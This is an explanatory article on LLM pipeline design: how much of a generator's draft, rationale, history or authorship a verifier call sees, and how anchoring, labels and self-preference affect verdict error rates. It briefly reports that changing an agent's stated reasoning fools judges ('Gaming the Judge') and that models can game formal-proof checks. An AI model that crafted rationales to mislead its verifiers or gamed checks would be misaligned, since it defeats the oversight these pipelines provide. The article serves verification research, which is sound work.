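# Keeping the verifier's context separate from the generator's in language-model pipelines

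## What a verifier call sees and how its mistakes are counted

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers often link several runs of such a program into a pipeline, in which one run writes an answer, a summary or a piece of code and another checks it. Each run, or model call, takes in text and returns text. The *generator* is the call that produces the work, which is called the *draft*. The *verifier* is the call that judges, corrects or accepts the draft. The same model can fill both roles. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) studies a simple version of this arrangement, in which a reviewer reads the question and the generator's full response, then keeps or corrects the answer.

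Suppose the generator writes a short biography of Marie Curie. The draft says she was born in Warsaw in 1867, shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910 and died in 1934. She actually won the chemistry prize in 1911. Whether a verifier catches the mistake depends partly on the model and partly on the text the pipeline's designer gives it. Reading a text can pull the verifier's verdict towards that text's claims, an effect called *anchoring*. Anchoring is measured against what the same verifier would have concluded without the text. Zhang and Shrestha found that reviewers often gave up their own correct answers after reading a wrong one.

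### What reaches a model call

A call's output depends on the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), the call's *context* (all the text it can read), and some randomness in the choice of words. Even if the same model wrote the Curie biography ten seconds earlier, the verifier call has no access to that exchange unless the pipeline puts it into the context.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* calls the interface stateless, meaning that the developer sends the whole conversation again with every request. Developers can include replies in that conversation that the model didn't write. OpenAI likewise describes each text-generation request as independent. Two calls are therefore separate unless the developer connects them. This is easy to do by accident, because both companies offer features that carry context between requests. A request to OpenAI can name a previous response or a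 stored conversation to include the earlier text, and some models can carry over their earlier reasoning too. Anthropic has a beta feature that keeps the conversation between requests.

A *fresh context* is a new call that carries over nothing from the generator's call except what the designer deliberately passes to it. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, its programming tool, that a reviewer in a fresh subagent (a helper with its own context) sees only the changed lines and the criteria they supply. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gives a longer list. A new subagent does not get the conversation or the files that the main session has read, but it does normally get its own system prompt, the project's standing instruction files, a snapshot of the code repository with its recent commits, and a task message. The main session's model writes that message, and in a review the main session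 has usually just produced the work. If the message asks the subagent to "confirm the dates, which I have already checked", the subagent's fresh context includes the main session's claim that it checked them. One kind of subagent, the fork, instead inherits the entire parent conversation.

### The items that can pass from one call to the other

| Item | In the Curie example |
|---|---|
| Task statement | The request for a short biography that gives the year of each Nobel Prize |
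| Source documents | A list of Nobel laureates, with the year 1911 |
| Draft | The biography, with the year 1910 |
| Rationale | "She isolated radium metal in 1910, and the prize honoured that work, so it dates from 1910" |
| Conversation history | The user's earlier remark that 1910 sounded right, and two discarded versions |
| Earlier reviews | A previous checker's note: "Dates fine, tone a little dry" |
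| Authorship | "You wrote this", or "A historian of science wrote this" |
| Other framing | "This text has passed fact-checking and needs a last look" |

The verifier can use the source document to settle which date is correct, and the task statement to see that the draft must include the years of both prizes. The *rationale*, the generator's reasoning for its draft, can mislead the verifier. It starts from a true fact, that Curie isolated radium metal in 1910, but reaches a false date, so a verifier that checks only the opening will find nothing wrong. *Framing* is any information about how to regard the draft, including who wrote it. It provides evidence about 1910 or 1911 only to the extent that a named author or an earlier check deserves trust.

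When a verifier is said not to see the generator's reasoning, "reasoning" can mean the working that many models write before they answer or the explanation they may present alongside the answer. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), the verifier receives the answer, its sub-claims and a paragraph of reasoning, but not the generator's internal chain of thought or earlier conversations. A pipeline that copies this design therefore still shows the verifier some of the generator's reasoning.

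History and authorship also overlap, because a text's position in a conversation indicates who wrote it. A verifier prompt in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) puts the candidate solution where the model's own previous reply would be, then asks for an audit of "the student's solution". The position marks the solution as the model's own, although the wording attributes it to a student. A designer who wants to withhold authorship has to control both position and wording.

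A verifier call can contain any combination of these items. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared four reviewers: one had the full production history, one had that history plus a first review, one had the original prompt and the finished work, and one had only the finished work. A pipeline can also withhold the draft. A call that contains only the question "In which year did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" cannot copy 1910 from the draft biography, and a later step can compare its answer with the draft.

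### A fresh context, a different model and an outside tool

A check described as "independent" may use a fresh context, a different model or a different kind of checker, and each change has a different effect on whether the wrong date is caught. A fresh context removes the text that gave the date as 1910, but if the model also learned that date in training, the new call will probably still approve it. A different model has different weights and may not share the mistake. An outside tool, such as a script that looks up the year in a database of laureates, does not rely on what a model learned in training.

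*VeriMath* (2026), which generates mathematics test questions, separates the verifier from the generator by using different prompts and decoding settings (which control how the model picks its words), but not a completely different model family. The verifier also reads the official answer and solution. "Separate verifier" is a fair description, but it doesn't specify what is in the verifier's context.

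*QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing mathematical proofs, reports that a model tended to accept its own arguments when it wrote and verified a proof in one session. Using separate calls to the same model kept the proof conversation out of the verifier's context, but the verifier still often missed subtle flaws in that model's proofs. This observation comes from building the system, not from a controlled experiment, but it suggests that a fresh context cannot remove habits stored in the model's weights.

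Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, ran the complementary comparison across 37 models. They gave every verifier the problem and the proposed answer, and varied how the verifier was related to the generator. Gains were larger when the verifier came from a different model family than when it was the same model. This result bears on which model to choose, not on whether to hide the generator's rationale. A stronger verifier can also raise accuracy without doing much verifying. Zhang and Shrestha had Qwen3-8B review answers to mathematics problems by the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The reviewed answers scored 33.2 points higher than Llama-3.1-8B alone, but 6.4 points lower than Qwen3-8B alone. Results for a two-model pipeline therefore need to include the verifier's *solve accuracy*, which is how often it gets the task right when it works alone.

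Outside tools also miss some mistakes. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) uses the word "verifier" only for a program that checks formal proofs in the Lean language, and has a model reviewer look for misread problems and for solutions that game the check. The program can establish that a theorem follows, but not that it is the theorem somebody wanted. Where a tool exists, it is usually the better check, and Anthropic's advice to Claude Code users starts with tests and builds, then turns to second opinions. Separating contexts matters most when the judge has to be a model.

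### Counting the mistakes

A verifier that accepts or rejects drafts can fail by accepting a wrong one or rejecting a right one. In an invented example, 60 of 100 drafts are right and 40 contain an error like Curie's 1910. The verifier accepts 54 of the right drafts and 20 of the wrong ones.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | Share of right drafts that the verifier accepts | 54 / 60 | 90% |
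| False-positive rate | Share of wrong drafts that the verifier accepts | 20 / 40 | 50% |
| Discrimination | True-positive rate minus false-positive rate | 90 − 50 | 40 points |
| Precision | Share of accepted drafts that are right | 54 / 74 | 73% |
| Recall | Same as the true-positive rate | 54 / 60 | 90% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2PR / (P + R) | 108 / 134 | 81% |

The verifier's F1 is 81% even though it accepts half of the errors. A verifier that accepted all 100 drafts would have a precision of 60%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 75%, only six points lower, even though its discrimination would be zero.

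Precision has a different weakness, since it depends on how good the drafts were before checking. Lu and colleagues subtract the generator's own accuracy from precision and call the difference verifier gain, which here is 73 − 60, or 13 points. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that the odds that an accepted draft is right equal the odds before checking times the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate. Here the odds before checking are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the ratio is 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. Their product is 2.7, which is 54 to 20. If the generator had been right only one time in five, the same verifier would have raised the odds from 0.25 to 0.45, and 69% of the accepted drafts would still be wrong.

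The word "positive" is confusing because papers use it in opposite ways. In the table, a positive is an accepted draft. Lu and colleagues use the same convention, as does *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which calls the true-positive rate sensitivity. Song counts a detected error as a positive. Under that convention, the same verdicts give the invented verifier a precision of 20 / 26, a recall of 20 / 40 and an F1 of 61%. *HALLMARK* (2026), which covers models that check citations, reports a false-positive rate over valid references, meaning the share of good work that the verifier flags. That rate is 10% for the invented verifier, whereas the false-positive rate in the table is 50%. Discrimination is the same under both conventions, since 50 − 10 is also 40.

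A single rate can improve without the verifier getting better at telling right drafts from wrong ones. Suppose a new prompt makes the verifier stricter, so that it accepts 45 of the 60 right drafts and 14 of the 40 wrong ones. Its false-positive rate falls from 50% to 35%, but its true-positive rate also falls, from 90% to 75%, so discrimination stays at 40 points. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), a study of checks on AI agents' actions before they run, uses the same difference between the two rates to detect this outcome, which its title describes.

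### The question in a form that a test can answer

With the same model and the same drafts, does removing an item from the context improve the verdicts?

The drafts have to stay the same because a verifier's error rates depend on which drafts it checks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models as both generators and verifiers. Verifiers recognised correct answers more reliably on easy problems, and they caught fewer of the errors that strong generators made. If a team upgrades its generator and its review step at the same time, it will not know which one changed the false-positive rate.

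A comparison should change only one item in the verifier's context at a time. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) compares 8,000 answers that models gave alone with 24,000 reviews in which a model had read another model's answer and justification, and notes that the difference cannot isolate the effect of seeing the answer. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) has a cleaner design for testing one piece of framing, the score from an earlier evaluation. In each of its 20 tasks, all eight judge models see the same answer text, and only the accompanying information varies.

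Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, show how strict such a test can be and why it needs both rates. They asked three models to find errors in step-by-step mathematics solutions, keeping the request byte-identical and varying only the text before it. The request followed no earlier text, a finished exchange in which the model had audited and repaired a different solution, or an unrelated exchange of matched length. Compared with the unrelated exchange, the audit history lowered the share of correct solutions that the models flagged by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording.

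On a matched set of wrong solutions, the models also let slightly more errors through. For one of them, Ministral-3-14B, the figures for the main wording convert to a true-positive rate that rose from 31% with an empty history to 37%, and a false-positive rate that rose from 3.1% to 4.3%. Discrimination as the table defines it, the difference between the two rates, therefore grew by about five points. But d′, a signal-detection statistic meant to separate the ability to tell right from wrong from the willingness to object, showed no detectable gain in any of the 15 combinations. A verifier that rejects two thirds of all correct work can increase the difference just by becoming more lenient. The difference is a good first check, but both rates belong in any report of a result. The direction of the effect also varies between models. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had screened out two further models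 that barely responded to framing, and one of these flagged more correct solutions after an audit.

Removing an item can also make verdicts worse. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), models that judged an answer without reasoning first were right 55.0% of the time when they saw only the answer and 84.8% of the time when they also saw a justification. When they could reason first, they were right 85.0% of the time without the justification and 90.8% with it. Human participants were right slightly more often without it (83.6%) than with it (80.9%).

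## How a shown draft, rationale or label pulls the verdict

To measure anchoring, Zhang and Shrestha had both models in a pair answer every question alone before either reviewed the other's answers. They formed 48 pairs from 12 open-weight models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, with 12 pairs for each of four domains: mathematics (2,500 questions), general knowledge (2,500), programming (832) and reasoning (901). In each pair, the stronger model reviewed the weaker and the weaker reviewed the stronger, for a total of 96 review directions. A program graded every answer.

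The review prompt warned that the proposed solution might be right or wrong, and told the reviewer to retain it if it was correct.

On most questions, both models are right or both are wrong, which reveals little about anchoring. It is easier to see on questions that the reviewer answers correctly alone and the generator gets wrong. After the reviewer read the generator's draft, the final answer was right on 40% of these questions when the stronger model reviewed and 17% when the weaker one did. The reviewer should have got nearly all of them right if reading the draft did no harm, because the models always picked their most likely next word and so each had one fixed solo answer per question.

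| | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reviewer was right alone: final answer is right | 40% | 17% |
| Only the generator was right alone: final answer is right | 76% | 85% |
| Reviewer's lost answers that became the generator's wrong answer | 53% | 65% |

The last row shows that more than half of the lost answers turned into the exact wrong answer in the draft, so the losses were not random. The draft's influence is clearest on the programming questions, because two models rarely write the same program by chance. The reviewer's solo program never matched the generator's, but after review its final program was identical to the generator's on 21% of the questions.

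One of the mathematics problems shows how this happens. It asks how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. Such a number must be the square of a prime, and its divisors are 1, the prime and the square itself. The largest prime whose square is below 1,000 is 31 (31² = 961), and there are 11 primes up to 31, so the answer is 11. Llama-3.1-8B, the generator, wrongly looked for primes "less than 31", so it listed them only as far as 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B, working alone, checked 31² and answered 11. When it reviewed the draft, it correctly wrote that the primes had to be less than or equal to 31, but it still copied the draft's list, which stops at 29, and answered 10.

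Reviewers stronger than the generator kept their right answer on 60% of these questions when the two models' solo accuracies were at least 14 points apart, and on 33% when they were closer. Weaker reviewers kept fewer right answers the further they were below the generator. Within a given pair, reviewers lost more right answers when their own solo solution had been long and when they had been less confident in its wording. The draft's length and confidence showed no clear relation to the losses. This suggests that how well the reviewer understands the problem matters more than how confident the draft looks, but these are correlations, and Zhang and Shrestha did not deliberately vary any of these features.

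### Was it the draft or the second look?

Any second pass might lose some right answers. Some decline would also be unsurprising because the questions were selected as ones the reviewer had already got right once. To test this, Zhang and Shrestha kept the reviewer, the prompt and the questions the same, but replaced the generator's answer with the reviewer's own earlier one. They used 500 questions each in mathematics and knowledge, and again counted the right answers that only the reviewer had.

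| Right answers the reviewer kept | Reviewing its own answer | Reviewing the generator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 467 of 468 | 306 of 468 |
| Knowledge | 449 of 493 | 218 of 493 |

The second look can therefore explain only a small part of the loss. In an earlier run on 1,000 mathematics questions, Ministral-8B correctly answered 22 that Qwen3-8B got wrong. It kept all 22 correct answers when it reviewed its own work but none when it reviewed Qwen3-8B's, and on 20 of the 22 questions it switched to Qwen3-8B's wrong answer.

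Self-review hardly improved on the models' first attempts, though. Each model's score stayed within five questions out of 500 of its score when answering alone. The reviewers mostly kept whatever answer the prompt contained, which did no harm when that answer was right.

The instruction to retain a correct solution might also have led reviewers to treat the draft as the default. Zhang and Shrestha removed that instruction in four of the directions and told the reviewer to commit to its own answer first, but reviewers then kept 55% of these right answers, compared with 61% under the original prompt.

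A more serious doubt is that the main runs had thinking mode, in which a model writes long working before it answers, switched off. Zhang and Shrestha reran one reviewer, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics with thinking on. When it reviewed the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, it kept 252 of the 270 right answers that only it had (93%, up from 77% without thinking), and only 3 of the 18 it lost became Llama-3.1-8B's answer. When it reviewed the stronger Qwen3-32B, it lost 21 of 64 such answers, and 14 of those became Qwen3-32B's wrong answer. The runs with thinking used random sampling, which may account for a few of the losses, but chance is unlikely to explain 14 matches with the draft's own mistake.

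Three Qwen3 models reviewed one another's answers, with thinking on for both generator and reviewer. Each model solved 96% to 98% of the questions alone, so they differed on few. On those few, reviewers kept 24 of the 48 right answers that only they had, and accepted 47 of the 48 that only the generator had. Thinking therefore appears to free a reviewer from a weaker generator's influence, but to do much less against a stronger one's. These results cover only one model family and 500 mathematics questions, which is thin support for a conclusion about today's reasoning models.

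In all these experiments the reviewer read both the generator's answer and its working, so the results don't show which one swayed the verdict. In the divisor problem, the reviewer picked up the mistake from the working by copying a list. If it had seen only the answer, "10", it could have copied only the conclusion.

### The rationale on its own

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, varied only the rationale. They collected answers to questions from four models, along with the reasoning that preceded each answer. Judge models then assessed each answer twice, once with only the question and the answer, and once with the reasoning as well. The judge had to reply with only the word "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so it could not reason first.

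Tu and colleagues report the judges' mistakes as shares of all answers. The table converts these into the two rates that matter for a verifier, the share of wrong answers it accepts and the share of right answers it rejects. The test used 500 short factual questions. The weaker generator, Qwen3-8B, answered 23% correctly, and the stronger one, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 46%. Each cell gives the rate without the reasoning, then the rate with it.

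| Generator | Judge | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 23% → 91% | 74% → 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 17% → 87% | 94% → 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% → 94% | 78% → 98% |
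| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% → 63% | 92% → 78% |

When the weak generator supplied the reasoning, the effect depended on the judge. Qwen3-8B accepted far more wrong answers once it saw the reasoning. The three stronger judges accepted fewer, which Tu and colleagues take as a sign that strong judges can use a rationale as evidence. The true-positive rates cast some doubt on that interpretation. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw the reasoning, its agreement with the truth rose from 76% to 84%, but the share of right answers it rejected also rose, from about a tenth to nearly half. Its discrimination, the share of right answers it accepted minus the share of wrong ones, fell from 62 points to 48. Its agreement still rose because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, which favored a stricter judge. Of the three stronger judges, only DeepSeek-V3.1 improved its discrimination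 here, from 46 points to 52.

The reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1 misled every judge. Without it, GPT-4o separated right from wrong answers very well, with a discrimination of 77 points, but with it the score fell to 9. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 80 points to about 15. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong, though they did not test that explanation on these chains. A team that upgrades its generator may therefore get fewer wrong drafts, but with rationales that are more likely to mislead the verifier.

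Overall accuracy can hide the problem. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B answered 94% of the questions correctly. When it judged these answers, its accuracy rose from 75% without the reasoning to 95% with it, but its false-positive rate also rose, from 40% to 87%. A judge that accepted every answer would have scored 94%. The gain that *Justified or Just Convincing?* reported for judges that saw a justification is also in overall accuracy, so it doesn't by itself show that they accepted fewer wrong answers.

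Tu and colleagues also tested models as judges on 70 right and 70 wrong answers to harder mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B's false-positive rate rose from 53% to 84% when the prompt included the reasoning. GPT-4o's rose from 1% to 9%, while that of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, fell slightly from 74% to 70%. So showing a rationale doesn't always make a weak judge accept more wrong answers, although this one accepted most of them either way.

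One of the chains of reasoning shown to the judge is about when Toyota first came to the United States, for which the reference answer is 1957. The generator's reasoning settles on 1958. It mentions that some sources give 1957 for the first imports, but dismisses that date on the grounds that 1958 is commonly accepted. A reader who doesn't know the date gets the impression that somebody has already considered the alternative. The judge does see the correct answer, but presented in a way that encourages the judge to reject it.

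Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant sentences of general knowledge to the reasoning, such as the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. The share of answers that GPT-4o accepted fell from 49% to 18% when the sentences came at the start of the reasoning, but only to 39% when they came at the end. With the sentences at the start, GPT-4o accepted 13% of answers when one sentence was made false and 23% when all four were. These results show that irrelevant text can change whether a judge accepts an answer, but they don't separate right answers from wrong ones, so they don't show whether the verdicts became better or worse.

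Tu and colleagues also had three Qwen3 models answer a question and judge the answer in the same output, then compared this with separate calls to the same model. Qwen3-8B accepted 49% of its own wrong answers when it judged them in the same output. A separate call also accepted 49% when given the answer with its reasoning, but 42% when given only the answer. The corresponding rates for Qwen3-14B were 60%, 58% and 46%. For these two models, using a separate call made almost no difference when it included the reasoning. Qwen3-32B, the largest of the three, accepted more wrong answers in separate calls, 74% with the reasoning and 77% without it, than the 68% it accepted in the same output.

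*Gaming the Judge* (2026) extends the finding to agents that carry out tasks on websites. Changing only the agent's stated reasoning, while keeping its actions and what it saw the same, raised judges' false-positive rates.

The evidence suggests that showing a judge the generator's rationale has mixed effects when the generator is weak and does harm when it is strong. The main gap in this evidence is that Tu and colleagues made their judges answer immediately. *Justified or Just Convincing?* found that a justification made much less difference to judges that could reason first. A judge that works through the question before giving its verdict may therefore be less swayed by a polished rationale than these figures suggest.

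### Whose turn, and whose answer

A draft's place in a chat model's context also shows who wrote it, since all text there belongs to either the user's turn or the model's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake in each kind of turn and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. In one condition, the user asks for 1 + 1, and the model continues a reply of its own that already contains the answer 3. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn.

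Tsui calls the relative drop in accuracy the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when the same errors appear in its own turn instead of the user's. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's turn and 28% in its own has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't use long reasoning, on errors ranging from trivial slips to mistakes inside multi-step mathematics. Two closed models also had blind spots, Claude 3.5 Haiku at 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 41.4%.

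These models evidently had the knowledge to fix the errors, since they fixed them in the user's turn. Tsui traces the failure to training. Ordinary instruction data consists mostly of polished replies, and the typical example contains no words like "Wait" or "However" that introduce a correction. Data written by reasoning models contains many of them. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from reasoning data reduced it by 76%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and some had a negative one, meaning they did slightly better with errors in their own turn.

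People building verifiers could easily read too much into the 64.5%, which comes from errors that Tsui inserted. When models were shown, in the user's turn, mistakes they had made themselves and left uncorrected, they caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to fix many of the rest. The experiment also can't separate the effect of authorship from that of position, because the turn marker changes both. In the own-turn condition, the model continues from its own error without being asked to check it, whereas a verifier is normally asked explicitly to review.

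Even so, moving the draft out of the model's own turn takes no extra resources and may help the model catch some errors it would otherwise miss, but it won't remove anchoring. Zhang and Shrestha placed every draft in the user's message, under the heading "Proposed solution", and their reviewers still abandoned their own answer in most cases where it was right and the draft was wrong.

Explicit labels have their own effect. In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, ran debates among five copies of the same model. Each copy saw its own previous answer and one from another copy, and the standard prompt identified which was its own. When the two answers differed, the researchers counted how often the copy switched to the other's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy).

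Their model of the debate splits the difference between these two rates into two parts:

conformity − obstinacy = [(belief in the peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (weight of the "peer" label − weight of the "self" label)] / total weight

The first part reflects what the agent already believed about the two answers. Because the agents are copies of one model, neither side has better beliefs on average, so this part should be near zero over many questions. Any remaining lean must come from the labels, so removing them from the prompt should eliminate it.

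Removing the labels mostly closed the gap between how often an agent moved to its peer's answer and how often it kept its own. With labels, Qwen2.5-32B moved to the peer's answer in 80% of disagreements on medical questions and kept its own in 19%. Without them, it moved in 51% and kept its own in 49%, so the gap fell from 0.608 to 0.024. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the labels pushed the agent towards its peer's answer. Both exceptions involved Mistral-7B, which leaned towards its own answers on the medical questions and on GSM8K. Removing labels didn't always bring the gap to zero. On the medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B went from favouring its peer by 0.151 to favouring itself by 0.157, which the theory doesn't predict.

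The labels did more to spread errors than to correct them. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, removing them cut an agent's rate of switching from a right answer to a wrong one by 64.3%, but cut its rate of switching from wrong to right by only 14.9%. That makes deleting these few words worthwhile. Even without the labels, the agent still adopted the other answer in half of all disagreements.

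Tsui's results can be reconciled with those of Choi and colleagues because the models saw different answers. Tsui's models stayed with errors in their own turn when the wrong answer was the only one they saw. Choi and colleagues' debating agents, which always saw a rival answer, abandoned their own for a peer's. Zhang and Shrestha's reviewers kept their own answer when they saw only that, and drifted to the generator's when they saw only the generator's. All three results fit a simple account in which a model tends to go along with an answer presented in the prompt, and labels and position alter how strongly. None of the three experiments tests that account directly, or tests a label such as "already checked".

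### Do models favour their own work?

Hiding the author's name is not enough to prevent bias if a model can recognise its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models preferred their own news summaries to those of others, and that this preference correlated with the ability to recognise them. Their work made self-preference a standard worry about using one model as both generator and judge, though later studies have considerably lowered estimates of its size.

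A summary has no single right answer, so it is hard to tell whether a model that prefers its own is biased or wrote the better one. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked with an answer key or a program. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with names removed and each pair shown in both orders. Much of the self-preference was justified. When exactly one of the two answers to a mathematics problem was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was correct 97% of the time.

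When Qwen2.5-72B's own mathematics answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. These are the errors a verifier is meant to catch. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but when they did, they were more likely to choose their own answer over the correct one. The answers were shown without model names, so removing labels could not have helped.

A judge may favour its own answer because it wrote it, or because it has trouble judging questions it got wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control that earlier work lacked. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, and replaced that answer with an equally wrong or inferior one from another model. If the judge favours the substitute just as much, authorship doesn't explain the preference. They repeated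 four earlier studies this way, including that of Panickssery and colleagues, with 16 models and 9 datasets.

On average, the judge's uncertainty explained 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured. In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed either no bias towards its own work or a bias against it. On reading-comprehension questions, for example, Llama-3.1-8B gave 33.5% of its vote to its own wrong answers, but it gave other models' wrong answers 7.6 points more. Some real self-preference remains. When judging replies to open-ended requests, Gemma-2-9B favoured its own inferior replies by 22.9 points more than comparable ones from other models.

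Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. But with the added control, Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that reasoning helps.

Hiding authorship in a pipeline is easy and sensible, and the debate results suggest that it can stop some bad switches. But when a model approves its own wrong draft, the most likely reason is that it can't solve the problem, and it would be nearly as likely to approve a wrong draft from another source.

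### When following the draft is right

Following the draft is defensible, because the wrong answers aren't identified in advance and another model's solution is evidence about the question. When a better model answers 11 and the reviewer gets 10, changing to 11 is usually right. The tendency to follow the draft loses some of the reviewer's right answers, but it also preserves right answers from the generator. In the second row of the first table, where only the generator was right, the final answer stayed right 76% of the time with a stronger reviewer and 85% with a weaker one.

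The reviewers did have some ability to tell good drafts from bad. Combining the rates in that table gives a rough estimate that, on questions the reviewer could solve alone, a wrong draft survived about three times in ten with a stronger reviewer and a little over half the time with a weaker one. In both cases, right drafts survived more often than that on questions the reviewer could not solve alone.

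Whether a model benefits from following the other model in its pair depends on which of the two is stronger. On about 26% of all questions, one model was right and the other wrong. Zhang and Shrestha's full breakdown gives the results for these questions as shares of all questions.

| Share of all questions | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Only the generator was right; final answer right | 5.8% | 15.7% |
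| Only the generator was right; final answer wrong | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Only the reviewer was right; final answer right | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Only the reviewer was right; final answer wrong | 9.8% | 6.1% |

A stronger reviewer gained right answers on 5.8% of the questions by reading the draft and lost them on 9.8%, so it would have done better on these questions by ignoring the draft. A weaker reviewer gained them on 15.7% and lost them on 6.1%, so following the draft made it much more accurate than it would have been alone.

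In a pipeline, those 15.7% don't count as a gain from review, because the generator had already supplied them. The weaker reviewer could only add the 7.5% of questions that it alone had right, and it added 1.4%. It also turned 2.5% from right to wrong. Anchoring does its harm when the draft is wrong, which is when a verifier is needed.

Following the generator's draft seems to help the pipeline when a weaker model reviews a slightly stronger one. Zhang and Shrestha compared such pairings in which review improved on the generator's results with those in which it made them worse. The helpful reviewers contributed right answers of their own at about the same rate as the harmful ones (23% against 25%), but kept more of the generator's right answers (92% against 72%). Reducing anchoring by making the reviewer more willing to object could therefore lead it to spoil more drafts than it fixes.

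The balance also depends on the quality of the drafts. Suppose a generator gets 95 of 100 drafts right. A reviewer that approves all of them is 95% accurate, and one that rejects two of the five wrong drafts and three of the right ones is 94% accurate. The first looks better by overall accuracy, but its false-positive rate is 100% because it approves every wrong draft. If rejecting a right draft only means another attempt, while an approved wrong one reaches a patient or a customer, the second reviewer is the better choice.

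## Answering check questions in a fresh context

A verifier that reads a wrong draft tends to agree with it. One remedy is *factored verification*, in which the pipeline turns the draft into check questions, answers each one in a fresh context without the draft, and then compares the answers with the draft.

The method suits drafts made of separate factual claims, such as biographies, lists and summaries. A mathematics problem with one final answer doesn't split up this way, so the nearest equivalent is blind solving, in which the verifier works through the whole problem without seeing the draft.

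### What each call sees

| Step | The call sees | The call must not see | Output in the Curie example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | The request and any source documents | – | A biography that dates the chemistry prize to 1910 |
| Plan | The request and the draft | The rationale | "In which year did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?", and a question for each other fact |
| Answer | One question and any source documents | The draft, the rationale, the other questions and their answers | "1911" |
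| Compare | One claim from the draft, its question and the new answer | The rationale | "Inconsistent" |
| Revise | The draft, the questions and answers, the results of the comparison | The rationale | The biography with the date 1911 |

The planning call needs the draft in its context to identify which claims to test. Each question it writes should include everything needed to identify the fact except the value being tested. For example, "When did she win it?" can't be answered in a fresh context, and "When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize?" has two correct answers because she won twice.

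The checking happens in the answering call. If the pipeline has a list of Nobel laureates, the model can read the year 1911 from it. Without documents, the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

The answer "1911" has to be compared with the draft's claim before it can confirm or contradict it. Anchoring could return when the model sees the claim again, but the task is now much smaller because the call only has to judge whether two short statements agree, not which of them is true. It needs the claim but not the argument about radium metal that led to it. For dates and numbers, a few lines of ordinary code can make the comparison.

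The revising call needs the whole draft and must choose between 1910 and 1911, though both dates may come from the same model. The procedure favours the newer answer, on the theory that models are more reliable when answering a narrow question than when mentioning a fact in passing. Rewriting can also change the draft's intent. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites an editing model that raised a score for how well sources support the text by 12.9 points but preserved the original intent in only 16.0% of cases.

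If the pipeline accepts a claim whenever the fresh answer matches it, the true-positive rate is the chance that the fresh call reproduces a correct claim, and the false-positive rate is the chance that it gives the same wrong answer as the draft. Hiding the draft can lower the false-positive rate only for errors that the model would not repeat on its own.

False alarms also add up over a long draft. If the fresh call confirms each correct claim 95% of the time, independently of the others, a draft with ten correct claims has only about a 60% chance of passing without a false alarm (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Rechecking a single disputed claim is therefore better than rejecting the whole draft.

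### Chain-of-Verification

The method goes back to Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. One model, Llama 65B, performed every step without documents or a search engine, guided by a few worked examples in each prompt. They tested four variants:

- **Joint:** one call writes the check questions and answers them, with the draft in its context.
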